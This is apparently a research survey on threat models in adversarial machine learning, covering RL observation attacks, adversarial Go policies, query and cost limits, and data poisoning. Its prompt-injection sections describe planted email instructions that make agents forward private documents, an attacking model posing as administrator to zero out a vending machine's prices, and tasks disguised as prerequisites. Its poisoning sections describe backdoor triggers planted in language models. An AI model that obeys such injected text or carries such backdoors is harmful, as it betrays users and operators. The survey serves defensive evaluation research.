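Suppose a car is keeping its lane. The attacker can trick it into decelerating 60% of the time, or into parking 40% of the time. The trick that then stops the car works 30% of the time while it is decelerating and 90% of the time while it is parking. Two successes in a row have a probability of 18% by way of decelerating and 36% by way of parking, so the attacker should begin with the harder trick. The best attack during lane keeping thus depends on the weakness of sensors that the car may use only for parking. (Choi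 and colleagues make this point too, although one sentence in their paper has the attacker prefer the route with the lower chance of success, apparently by mistake.)

Attempts carry no penalty in this model, so the attacker tries at every step and plans only where to steer the car. Choi and colleagues give the attacker a soft deadline, under which reaching the target sooner is worth more. They note that with a hard deadline the best move would also depend on the time left, as it does for the attacker with a single strike. The paper describes work in progress and has no experiments on real systems. Its model also leaves out attempts that go wrong in a third way, such as a fake obstacle that makes the car swerve when the attacker wanted it to brake.

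### Altering what an agent observes

Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who changes only what such an agent observes. In the paper's example, the attacker shifts the GPS position reported to a car without changing the car's real position, and the car steers into a wall.

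They call this a state-adversarial decision process. For each true state s, a set B(s) lists the observations that the attacker may substitute, so B(s) is a permitted set that applies at every step. If the agent's policy π is fixed, the reward it can expect under the worst attack satisfies

V(s) = min over o in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | o) · E[ r + γV(s′) ]

where π(a | o) is the probability that the agent takes action a on observing o, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The term γV(s′) is what an attack on a single image lacks. An attacker may accept a small loss of reward now in order to lead the agent into a state where the next false observation will do more harm. Lin and colleagues, whom Zhang and colleagues cite, studied an attacker of this sort who could interfere at only some of the steps and lured the agent towards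 a chosen state.

An attacker of this kind can reverse the ranking of policies. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, where the best policy without an attacker takes one action in the first state and the other action in the other two. By misreporting the state, the attacker makes every action wrong and reduces the reward to zero. An agent that acts at random still earns some reward because it ignores its observations. Zhang and colleagues also prove that when an attacker is present, there may be no single policy that is best in every state.

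Another of their theorems limits the damage. The loss of expected reward is at most

2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · (largest reward) · (largest change in the agent's action probabilities)

This bound is loose. If γ is 0.99, the first three factors come to about 19,800 times the largest reward, while no agent can lose more than 200 times the largest reward. The bound is therefore informative only if false observations change the action probabilities by less than about 1%. In practice, the theorem was useful because it led to a training method that penalises such changes, which made agents considerably more robust. Adding attacked observations to the training data had worked less well. On the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an earlier attempt raised the score under attack only from −21 to −5.

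The attacker can also be trained by reinforcement learning against a fixed agent. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) alternates between training the agent and training the attacker, so each is trained against a recent version of the other.

Those studies are old, but the quality of the search still affects such measurements, as it does for images. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attacks agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. It limits the change to each pixel at every step and automates the choice of attack method and settings. On 26 Atari games, this automation raised the normalised loss of reward from 0.497 to 1.034. However, the search could also choose the maximum pixel change, so some of the extra damage may come from larger permitted changes rather than a better search.

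### Opponents who make only legal moves

Altering observations requires access to the agent's sensors or their output. An opponent in a game has no such access, but can choose moves that lead to situations the agent handles badly. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from their own setting because, in a game, both players see the true state and the opponent's moves change it. The rules of the game determine which moves are allowed. On a full-sized Go board, an opponent can play on at most 361 points each turn or pass, and every legal game is a valid example.

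Gleave and colleagues showed in 2020 that opponents could defeat trained agents in this way in simulated contests between humanoid robots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading Go program, at superhuman settings. The opponent won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, though it did not play Go well itself. The same strategy worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

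KataGo remained vulnerable after adversarial training against the attack. The programs are from 2022, but the result shows that an agent stronger than any human can lose to a weak player who looks for its mistakes. The attack also seems realistic, because the attacker needed only what an ordinary opponent has.

### Prompt injection

Agents built on language models read web pages, emails and files while they work for a user. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in that material, such as a line in an email that tells the agent to forward private documents. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual threat model, in which the attacker may replace something the agent retrieves, but not the user's request, the developer's instructions, the agent's past actions or the model.

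This is also an attack on observations. The user's real mailbox stays the same until the agent acts on the false message. But the limit concerns where the attacker can write, with no requirement that the new text stay close to the old. If h is everything the agent has read so far, then

U(h) = { h′ : h′ is identical to h outside the attacker's slot }

A chat model can refuse a harmful request, but an agent under prompt injection must still finish the user's task, ignoring the planted instruction while using the genuine information around it. On one small model, the PromptGuard detector cut one attack's success rate from 46.2% to 0.2%. But the agent then completed only 16.2% of users' tasks, compared with 31.9% with no defence, which would help an attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working.

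*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model, also called GPT-Red, that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. Its action space is unusually explicit. GPT-Red may change either one tool response, such as a search result, or a small set of unprivileged files. It may not change privileged files, such as the one that holds the user's standing instructions for the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it is replacing, and it can run a limited number of trials against the target model. Programs and other language models check each attack, for example its length and whether its format matches the tool's real output, and GPT-Red gets no reward for an invalid one. If it replaces an image, the new image must still contain the facts the user needs.

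Most of GPT-Red's repeated moves are trial runs. It drafts an attack, tests it, reads the result and revises, but usually only the final version counts. Wallace and colleagues found that another attacking model succeeded more often when it could learn from each trial than when it made the same number of independent attempts. The trials sometimes reveal the target's whole sequence of actions and the probabilities it gave to each token. Many outside attackers would not have this information, so the threat model assumes a well-informed attacker, though it strictly limits where the attacker may write.

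In one test, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a public competition and succeeded more often than the human competitors had. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. GPT-Red also practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real machine. It posed as an administrator and cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It also ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell at that price, and cancelled another customer's order.

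OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red then succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts on average in the competition scenarios. GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9% of a separate set of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. The 4% figure leaves out the other safeguards of a finished product, which would help the defender. But it is an average over attempts, and an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 56% of the time. Attempts on the same scenario are not independent, so the true figure could be well below that.

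### Chains of small attacks

*DREAM* (Lu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests attackers who work through a series of steps. Its library contains 1,986 elementary attacks on 349 simulated environments, such as a shop's fraud system. Some attacks gather information, others plant something for later use, and the rest do the harm. The attacker sends them to the agent as messages rather than planting them in text the agent reads.

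Each attack lists the information it requires, such as a customer number, and this limits which sequences of attacks are possible. The attacker can use the number in one environment only after learning it, perhaps in a different environment. Without these requirements, the library would allow about 3 × 10¹⁶ chains of five attacks, far too many to try. A language model therefore plans the chain as it goes.

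1. It retrieves 20 to 30 attacks that suit what it has learned so far.
2. It scores each one for its likely effect, for how much of the required information is already known, and for whether it opens up a new environment.
3. It sends the best one to the agent and records anything useful in the reply.
4. If the attack fails, it goes back to an earlier point and tries another branch.

Success rates across 12 models, which newer models have since replaced, ranged from 24% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 83% for Qwen3-235B. These rates are somewhat uncertain, because the same paper's breakdown by type of harm gives Claude an average of 48%.

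Lu and colleagues report that severity grows faster than the length of the chain, from about 1.5 for one step to more than 10 for five. Part of this growth is automatic because a chain's score is the sum of its steps' rewards, but five steps worth 1.5 each would total at most 7.5. They also recorded each failed five-step chain under its longest successful part, so the five-step group contains only successful chains. The rest of the increase may be real, because later steps can use what earlier ones found. They also claim that chains of five steps across five environments are 4.8 times as severe as single attacks, but they have little data for this because few chains visited that many environments.

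### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

DREAM's attacker chooses from a fixed list of moves but adapts their order. Many tests of prompt injection instead fix the whole attack in advance and count how often it succeeds. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but they test the defence against only a tiny part of the attacker's action space.

Two of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke work by changing the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that revised its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. In a competition with over 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt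 Sandwiching. One attack from the automated search presented the malicious task as a step that the agent had to complete before it could do the user's work. Repeating the user's request does not stop this attack, because the agent treats the malicious task as part of carrying out that request.

An attacker can also have more freedom than a fixed list of attacks allows, but less than free writing. PIPETTE describes an existing search that may only apply listed rewriting rules, from *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing attacks and defences. PIPETTE's own experiments test only the two extremes, with five fixed attacks and two searches, TAP and GENETIC, that let a language model rewrite the injection freely. The searches made up to about 250 attempts on each task and could see everything the agent did. The table gives attack success rates on AgentDojo.

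| Model and defence | Fixed attacks, average of five | TAP | GENETIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 13.5% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0.4% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 17.7% | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 0.5% | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, built-in training only | 47.3% | 50% | 92.5% |
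| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 2.2% | 5% | 10% |

Judged by the fixed attacks, SecOPD and PIPETTE are equally good defences for Qwen3.6-27B. GENETIC succeeds six times as often against SecOPD.

The rise from 0.5% to 30% may partly reflect the choice of tasks rather than adaptation alone. The fixed attacks covered 420 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task, while the searches covered 40 of these, chosen because fixed attacks had already worked on them against a different, undefended model. The five fixed attacks succeeded 11 times in total against SecOPD. If those successes were on 11 different combinations, all among the 40, the fixed attacks would have reached 27.5% on the same tasks. That is unlikely, but ruling it out would require the fixed attacks' results on those 40 combinations. The two searches can be compared directly because they attacked the same tasks with the same freedom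 to write, and GENETIC did better than TAP in every row.

A fixed list of attacks can also do better than a search. One of the five fixed attacks, which imitates the markers that separate speakers in a chat, succeeded 30.5% of the time on undefended Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 17.5% for GENETIC. A free search could have written the same text, so this looks like another case of hardness inversion. The language model that did the rewriting had only about 4 billion parameters, and a more capable one might have found this attack. A careful test should therefore run the known attacks as well as the search.

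A large collection of successful attacks may contain only a few strategies. He et al. compared two automated attackers as sources of training data for a small model. PISmith broke 68.8% of the training tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.4% and produced 4,282. After reinforcement learning on PISmith's larger collection, the strongest of three new attacks still succeeded against the model 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. The likely reason is that both attackers kept rewording a few successful strategies. PIPETTE's own attacker earns an extra reward when the strategies already in its collection don't explain a new success. After the same training on its injections, the strongest attack succeeded 20% of the time.

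The same difference appears with GPT-5.6. It resisted every recorded human attack from the competition, apart from one that the automatic grader had wrongly counted as a success. OpenAI had also kept sets of GPT-Red's attacks out of training, including the strongest ones and whole types of task, and GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these, depending on the set. Some of those failures may be grading errors, but a test that used only the human attacks would have revealed no remaining weaknesses.

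## Limits on queries, computing, money and poisoned data

An attacker who may write anything can still run out of money, time or attempts. The two searches in the PIPETTE tests used up to about 250 attempts on each task, which is easy in a laboratory but may be impossible against a company that bans an account after ten attempts. A threat model can express such a limit in three ways. In the table, c(x, x′) is the cost of turning the starting point x into the input x′, and g(x) is what the attacker gains if the attack succeeds.

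| Form of the limit | What the attacker looks for |
| --- | --- |
| Hard cap, C | Any successful x′ with c(x, x′) ≤ C |
| Price | The successful x′ with the largest g(x) − c(x, x′), provided this is above zero |
| Minimum gain, τ | Any successful x′ with g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ |

A norm ball sets a hard cap on the attacker's cost, measured as distance. Requiring a minimum gain also caps the cost, but this cap, g(x) − τ, depends on the starting point x.

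### Attacks that have to pay for themselves

In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues expressed the attacker's limit as a price. Each change to an email has a price, and the spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets the email past the filter. The spammer makes those changes only if they cost less than the gain from getting through, which includes avoiding any penalty for a blocked email. This gives a quick test for emails that aren't worth disguising. If each cent spent lowers the filter's score by at most 2 points, and getting an email through gains the spammer 3 cents, then disguising an email more than 6 points above the threshold costs more than it gains.

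Lowd and Meek define the adversary's cost function as Σ aᵢ|xᵢ′ − xᵢ|, a weighted L1 distance in which aᵢ is the weight for changing feature i by one unit. The function has the same value for an increase in a feature as for an equal decrease, and it has no natural meaning for a category such as the type of phone.

In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) allow any cost function that is zero only when the input is unchanged. Their main examples are fraud and loan applications, where they consider the attacker's expenses more relevant than whether anyone would notice a change. For card fraud, they assume that disguising the device costs $0.10, a new email address $0.20 and a new payment card about $20. They count the transaction amount as the attacker's gain.

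Suppose a detector gives a fraudulent transaction a score of 1.0 and blocks any transaction that scores above zero. Disguising the device lowers the score by 0.3, a new email address lowers it by 0.4, and a new card lowers it by 0.9. The two cheap changes, the device and the email address, together leave a score of 0.3, and the card alone leaves 0.1, so the detector still blocks the transaction in both cases. The cheapest way to evade it is therefore to use a new card and disguise the device, which costs $20.10.

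| Transaction | Profit from the cheapest evasion | Cap of $30 | Price | Minimum gain of $10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $15 | −$5.10 | Attack | No attack | No attack |
| $25 | $4.90 | Attack | Attack | No attack |
| $200 | $179.90 | Attack | Attack | Attack |

With a $30 cap, the detector would fail the test on the $15 transaction, although no sensible thief would make that attack. With a $20 cap, it would pass even on the $200 transaction, which is worth attacking. The result also depends on what each price covers. If the new card works twice, the thief can use it for two $15 transactions, spend $20.20 in all and make $9.80, a profit that doesn't show up when costs are set for one input at a time.

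Kireev and colleagues search for attacks by repeatedly making the change that most improves the detector's score per dollar. With a budget of $10, too small for a new card, they got 45.3% of real transaction records misclassified, averaged over three kinds of model. With $30, they got 56.6%. The average successful attack made a profit of about $10 to $125, depending on the model. These profits depend on assumed prices, but a defender doesn't need exact prices, because a detector that withstands attackers with low costs also withstands those who pay more.

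The form of the limit also affects defences. Adversarial training against a hard cap protects a small loan as much as a large one. On the loan data, this training sometimes increased the profit of attackers who chose their targets by value. Training against a minimum gain worked better against these attackers and about as well against attackers with a fixed budget. A simpler defence is to ignore every feature that an attacker could buy. This was enough for detecting automated Twitter accounts, where accuracy fell only from 77.5% to 77.3%. On card fraud, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5%.

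### Queries

A black-box attacker has to learn from the system's answers. Some systems return a score, which shows whether a change to the input helped even if the label stays the same. Others return only the label, so each answer is less informative.

A careless attacker quickly runs out of queries. Estimating the gradient for a CIFAR-10 image by changing one number at a time takes 3,073 queries, one for the original image and one for each of its 3,072 numbers. Twenty steps of PGD would take about 61,000. Practical attacks save queries by changing many numbers at once or by trying only promising changes, but the attack by Kireev and colleagues still needs thousands of queries for each record.

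How hard it is to make a given number of queries depends on the attacker's access to the model. A thief with a copy of the fraud detector can query it thousands of times in seconds. Without a copy, the thief must attempt a payment for each query, and any attempt may get the card blocked. Suppose each query carries an independent 0.1% risk of a ban. An attacker who needs n queries then finishes without a ban with probability 0.999ⁿ. This is 97% for the 27 queries that TextFooler's search used under strict filters, 78% for the 250 attempts of the PIPETTE searches, and about 1% for the 4,400 queries that GeneticAttack's search used. With no risk of a ban, GeneticAttack's search would be the better choice because it succeeded slightly more often.

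Attackers can get around a cap on queries by opening more accounts, or by developing the attack on a similar model of their own and sending the target a single finished input. A threat model should therefore specify whether the cap applies to each account, each person or each input, and whether the attacker has a substitute model.

### Whether to limit computation

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that many defences for image classifiers worked only by making the gradient hard to use, and that attackers could easily get around this. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) quotes their view that it is "not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially", for example to fewer than several thousand steps.

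The best argument for this view is that a defender can't control how much computation attackers run on their own machines. A defense that passes a test with a low cap may therefore fail against an attacker who keeps going. The botnet detector RLN seemed secure until MOEVA ran for longer, and a criminal could run it that long too. Perplexity filters for chat models had also looked secure because attacking them took more computation. Cryptographers do assume that attackers have limited computing power, but they set the limit far above what anyone could reach. A few thousand steps against an image classifier take little computation, and computers keep getting cheaper.

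Eykholt and colleagues reply that the other parts of a system limit what an attacker can do to the model. (Kevin Eykholt has designed attacks himself, and led the study of stickers on stop signs.) An attacker has to gain access, study the model and avoid notice before an adversarial example is useful. Studying the model often means sending it many unusual queries, which a defender can detect and block. But researchers usually test a defence by giving the attacker unrestricted access to the model alone, so these tests don't measure the benefit of monitoring queries. All 31 evasion defences in a widely used IBM toolbox either filter the model's inputs or change its training.

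Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a 2023 attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, makes extra requests that hide the improper one. With complete records of who had looked at what, the attack hid the target request 77% of the time, and none of the covering requests raised an alarm. With partial records, it hid the target request 70% of the time, and only 25% of the covering requests avoided an alarm. Eykholt and colleagues take partial records to mean about 24,700 requests a week, and estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe 140 a week. That estimate is probably too low, since a doctor may also see colleagues' requests, but even ten times as many would be far fewer than 24,700. The attacker also needs full knowledge of the detection software, and hospital staff who could get that knowledge might be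 able to switch the software off.

Those who argue for and against capping an attacker's resources are mostly talking about different resources. A defender can limit queries to its own machine but not computation on the attacker's. A cap therefore belongs in a threat model if the evaluator can name what enforces it, such as a login, a fee or a person who reviews alerts. That enforcement also needs testing. Eykholt and colleagues report that simple detectors could stop existing attacks before they start, but the designers of those attacks had no reason to hide their queries. An attacker who knew about the detector could send queries more slowly or spread them over many accounts.

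### How many poisoned documents

When an attacker poisons training data, the unit used to measure the attacker's budget can matter more than the budget's size. Researchers used to state the budget as a percentage of the training data. A fixed percentage is a huge amount of text for a large model, so large models looked hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor. They trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not.

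Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. If poisoning the largest model also required 0.0035% of its training data, an attacker would need about 5,400 documents, more than 20 times the true number. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

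These were simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Work from 2026 shows that the number needed is not always 250. *SilentCall* (2026) studied backdoors that make an agent use a tool. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent run a harmful command, and gave the poisoned model ordinary clean training afterwards. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model answer in German whenever a certain name appeared, using poisoned examples that contained only lists of numbers.

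| Source | Poisoned examples | Share of the data | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Souly and colleagues | 250 | 0.00016% to 0.0035% | Backdoor at all four sizes |
| *SilentCall* | Fewer than 750 | Up to about 49% | No backdoor in any run |
| Hu and colleagues | 2,500 | 0.0005% | Worked on 1.4% of prompts |
| Clarke and colleagues | 5,000 | 100% | Never answered in German |
| Clarke and colleagues | 5,000 | 4.8% | Answered in German 72% of the time |

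*SilentCall* supports counting poisoned examples rather than measuring their share of the data. Across its 161 training runs, backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, and the share of poisoned data was not consistently related to success. Hu and colleagues show that a harder behaviour may need far more poisoned examples. Their 1.4% success rate comes from a single run and counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. When they poisoned 0.1% of the data, 200 times as much, the rate was 10.5% for a rare trigger that the attacker has to plant and 92.7% for one that occurs naturally in users' requests.

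The strangest result is in the last two rows, where adding clean data made the attack work. If every training example contains the name, nothing in the data links the hidden influence to the name rather than to number lists in general. Clean lists without the name supply that contrast. This may also qualify the fine-tuning result of Souly and colleagues, who always matched their poisoned examples with an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, which the model refused. Every run therefore included the contrast, however much other clean data they added.

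Even a limit on the number of poisoned examples doesn't account for which examples the attacker chooses. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) kept the model, the clean data, the behaviour and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and the attack's success rate still ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples were used. A test that picks them at random may greatly underestimate an attacker who picks them well.

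When an attacker wants to make a model worse in general, the amount of poisoned data is best measured as a percentage of the training set. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the loss of quality on clean text roughly follows Cεᵃ, where ε is here the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. Large training sets therefore protect against this attacker. If a were 1.5, the same number of poisoned documents in ten times as much data would do about a thirtieth of the damage.

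### What poisoning costs

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) put prices on these quantities in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures later. Some addresses are on domains whose registration has lapsed. Anyone who buys one of these domains can choose which pictures future users download from it, while the captions stay the same.

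An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 408 million images, for $60 a year. That is about 41,000 images, at about 0.15 cents each. With $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a much older collection of faces. Those shares amount to about 200,000 images in LAION-400M but only about 600 in FaceScrub.

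The images an attacker needs may cost more than the average image. To make a model mislabel one chosen picture, Carlini and colleagues needed images whose existing captions already mentioned the wrong label. They picked 1,000 such images that an attacker could have controlled for $1,000 in total, and replaced them in their own copy of the data. The attack worked 60% of the time with 0.00025% of the collection poisoned.

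An attacker who poisons Wikipedia text is limited mainly by time. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but many training sets use snapshots that Wikipedia makes on a published schedule by going through the articles in order. An attacker who predicts when the process will reach an article can edit it just beforehand, and the snapshot will keep the edit even after editors undo it.

The prices date from 2022 and 2023. Six of the ten collections have since added integrity checks, which let a user detect that a picture has changed. Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack, but their results show that a budget in dollars is useful because a defender can use it to judge who could afford the attack, which isn't possible with a percentage or a count.

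### Working out an attacker's limits from an attack

Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) prove in *SHERLOC* that a defender can't infer an attacker's limits from one observed attack on a linear model. Whatever the defender assumes about any two of the attacker's knowledge, limits and goal, some version of the third would make that attack the best one available.

If a linear classifier has the score 3x₁ − 4x₂ + b, at least three attackers would lower x₁ by 0.1 and raise x₂ by 0.1.

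| What the attacker believes the weights are | Limit | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and −4, correctly | L∞ of 0.1 | Lower the score |
| 1 and −1, wrongly | L2 of 0.141 | Lower the score |
| 3 and −4, correctly | L2 of 0.141 | Lower a second output of the model, x₁ − x₂ |

Watching more attacks on a linear model often reveals nothing more about the attacker, because the best change is the same for every input. In a nonlinear model the best change varies, so each new attack rules out some explanations of the attacker's behaviour. In simulations with quadratic models, Choi and colleagues recovered the attacker's goal and limits almost perfectly from many attacks. Their recovery score is 1 when the estimate is as good as knowing the truth, 0 when it is no better than the initial guess, and negative when it is worse. The attacker's knowledge was harder to recover. With 12 input numbers it scored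 at most 0.50, and going from 100 observed attacks to 5,000 barely improved it. Recovery was also worse on real data. For handwritten digits, the goal scored 0.87 to 0.95 but the limits only 0.19 to 0.49.

Prior information also narrows the possibilities, though sometimes not by much. Choi and colleagues assumed they knew the general shape of the limits on a linear model but not which features those limits favoured. Recovery was perfect with two input numbers but scored 0.07 with 16.

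A defender often doesn't need to identify the attacker correctly, because attackers who behave alike call for the same defence. In tests on linear models where the defender had to infer the attacker's knowledge, the inference was often wrong, but training against the inferred attacker still gave 89% to 100% of the benefit of training against the real one. This holds only while the attacker keeps behaving the same way. If the weights behind the score changed to 3 and 4, and only the first attacker in the table learned of it, that attacker would now lower both numbers by 0.1, while the other two would carry on as before. A change of 0.12 to one number would be a more direct clue to the attacker's identity, because the first attacker's limit rules it out and the other two limits allow it.

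## Ranking attacks when their permitted moves differ

An attack's success rate depends on how well it searches, what the attacker may change, what they know and how long they can keep trying. A higher rate therefore shows a better search only if the other three are the same.

Permitted sets are easiest to compare when one contains the other. Let R(U) be the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly whatever the attacker chooses from U(x). If U₁(x) is contained in U₂(x) for every x, the defender does no better against the larger set:

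R(U₂) ≤ R(U₁)

Researchers can rarely compute R, so they run an attack and measure R̂, the share of inputs on which the attack fails, which is never below R. Now suppose the attack on the larger set leaves the higher accuracy, so that R̂₂ > R̂₁. Then

R(U₂) ≤ R(U₁) ≤ R̂₁ < R̂₂

Hardness inversion occurs when an attack with a larger set of permitted moves leaves the model more accurate than an attack limited to a subset of those moves. If the attack on the smaller set leaves 60% accuracy and the attack on the larger set leaves 70%, the second attack missed a successful input for at least 10% of the starting points. The attacker can easily fix this by adding the first attack's results to the second's, since the larger set allows them all.

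Average success rates can hide an inversion. Suppose that, out of 100 images, the attack limited to the smaller set of moves fools the classifier on images 1 to 40, and the attack with the larger set fools it on images 21 to 70. The second attack looks better, by 50 to 40, but it fails on 20 images where the first succeeds. Counting every image on which either attack succeeds gives 70. Researchers should therefore compare the attacks on each input, with the same model and the same goal. Finding no inversions doesn't prove that either search was thorough, because both may have failed on the same inputs.

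Most pairs of permitted sets are not nested. For example, the sets of changes allowed by the usual L1, L2 and L∞ limits for CIFAR-10 overlap, but none contains another. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual L1 limit as 12. Changing every number in an image by 8/255, which the L∞ limit allows, gives an L1 size of 96. An L2 change of 0.5, the largest the L2 limit allows, gives an L1 size of 27.7 when spread evenly over the image. Changing a single number by 1 satisfies only the L1 limit. Inclusion therefore gives no reason to expect any of these attackers to do better than the others.

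### Ordering what attackers know

Fenaux and Kerschbaum rank attackers' knowledge separately from their moves. They represent each kind of knowledge as an oracle, a device that answers the attacker's queries. One oracle dominates another if a reasonably fast program can use the first oracle's answers to compute the second's. An attacker with the dominating oracle can then copy anything an attacker with the other oracle does.

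For knowledge of the model, the order runs as follows.

- The parameters dominate everything else, because an attacker who has them can run the model and read off its architecture.
- The model's scores dominate its labels, because the label is the one with the highest score.
- The exact architecture dominates a list of possible architectures.

None of these relations can be reversed. A label doesn't determine the scores, and many nonlinear networks can give the same answers to any finite set of queries. Scores and architecture can't be ranked against each other.

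Fenaux and Kerschbaum build similar orders for knowledge of the data, the training procedure and any extra defences, so many attackers cannot be ranked against each other. For example, one may have the model's parameters but no data, while another has the training data and the training program but not the trained model.

Hardness inversion can also happen when attackers differ in knowledge. Some systems return scores for only the few most likely labels. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, found that attacks using these partial scores did worse than attacks using labels alone, even though an attacker who receives the scores could ignore them and use the top label. The researchers had just improved on the best earlier attack using partial scores by adapting methods from a better-studied setting. The likely explanation is that few people had worked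 on partial-score attacks.

Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found that some papers gave a new attack more knowledge than the older attacks they compared it with. In one case, Suya and colleagues gave the older attack the same kind of help, a set of substitute models, and the paper's claim that its new attack was better no longer held.

### Four transfer attacks on ImageNet

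In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts an input on a substitute model and sends it to the target without querying the target first. Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared four such attacks on undefended ImageNet classifiers, using the success rates that each attack's designers had published.

| Attack | Limit on the change | Target models | Average success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIA | L∞ of 10/256 | 5 | 93.48% |
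| ATA | L0 of 1,024 pixels, changed in any way | 3 | 79.65% |
| LGV | L∞, size not stated | 3 | 72.4% |
| SSAH | L∞ of 8/256 | 1 | 19.14% |

BIA may make every change that SSAH may make, and others besides, so its attacker had more moves. Neither ATA's permitted set nor BIA's contains the other. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, ATA may completely replace about 2% of the pixels, while BIA may change every pixel by up to about 4% of the full range. Fenaux and Kerschbaum call the comparison "disparate" and suspect that BIA leads partly because it is a better algorithm and partly because the limits differ.

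The attacks were also tested on different target models, which affects the ranking. On the two targets that BIA and ATA share, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, BIA averages 95.8% and ATA 75.7%, so the gap is 20 points instead of 14. SSAH shares no target with BIA and one with ATA, and ATA succeeded 87.46% of the time on that target. ATA and LGV share none, so the table doesn't show which is better. LGV's average is low mainly because it succeeded only 45.4% of the time on Inception-v3, which was also BIA's hardest target.

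It isn't clear how much SSAH's attacker knew. Fenaux and Kerschbaum rank this attacker as having more data than the others, but elsewhere in the same paper they list it as having only data unrelated to the target's.

### The relative performance score

A success rate also counts mistakes that the model would have made without any attack. To correct for this, Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose the relative performance score:

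score = s² − b²

where s is the error rate under attack and b is the error rate on unaltered inputs. It runs from −1 to 1 and is negative if the attack does worse than submitting the originals. BIA's targets misclassified 25.14% of unaltered images on average, so its score is 0.9348² − 0.2514², or about 0.81.

The effect of squaring is easier to see in the form

s² − b² = (s − b)(s + b)

The first factor, 0.683 for BIA, is the error that the attack adds. The second, 1.186 for BIA, grows with both error rates. The table shows the effect in four invented cases. Its last column gives the share of the model's correct answers that the attack overturned, (s − b)/(1 − b), assuming the attacker doesn't change inputs the model already gets wrong.

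| Errors before the attack | Errors under attack | Added errors | Score | Correct answers overturned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 45% | 40 points | 0.20 | 42% |
| 40% | 80% | 40 points | 0.48 | 67% |
| 5% | 100% | 95 points | 0.998 | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 50 points | 0.75 | 100% |

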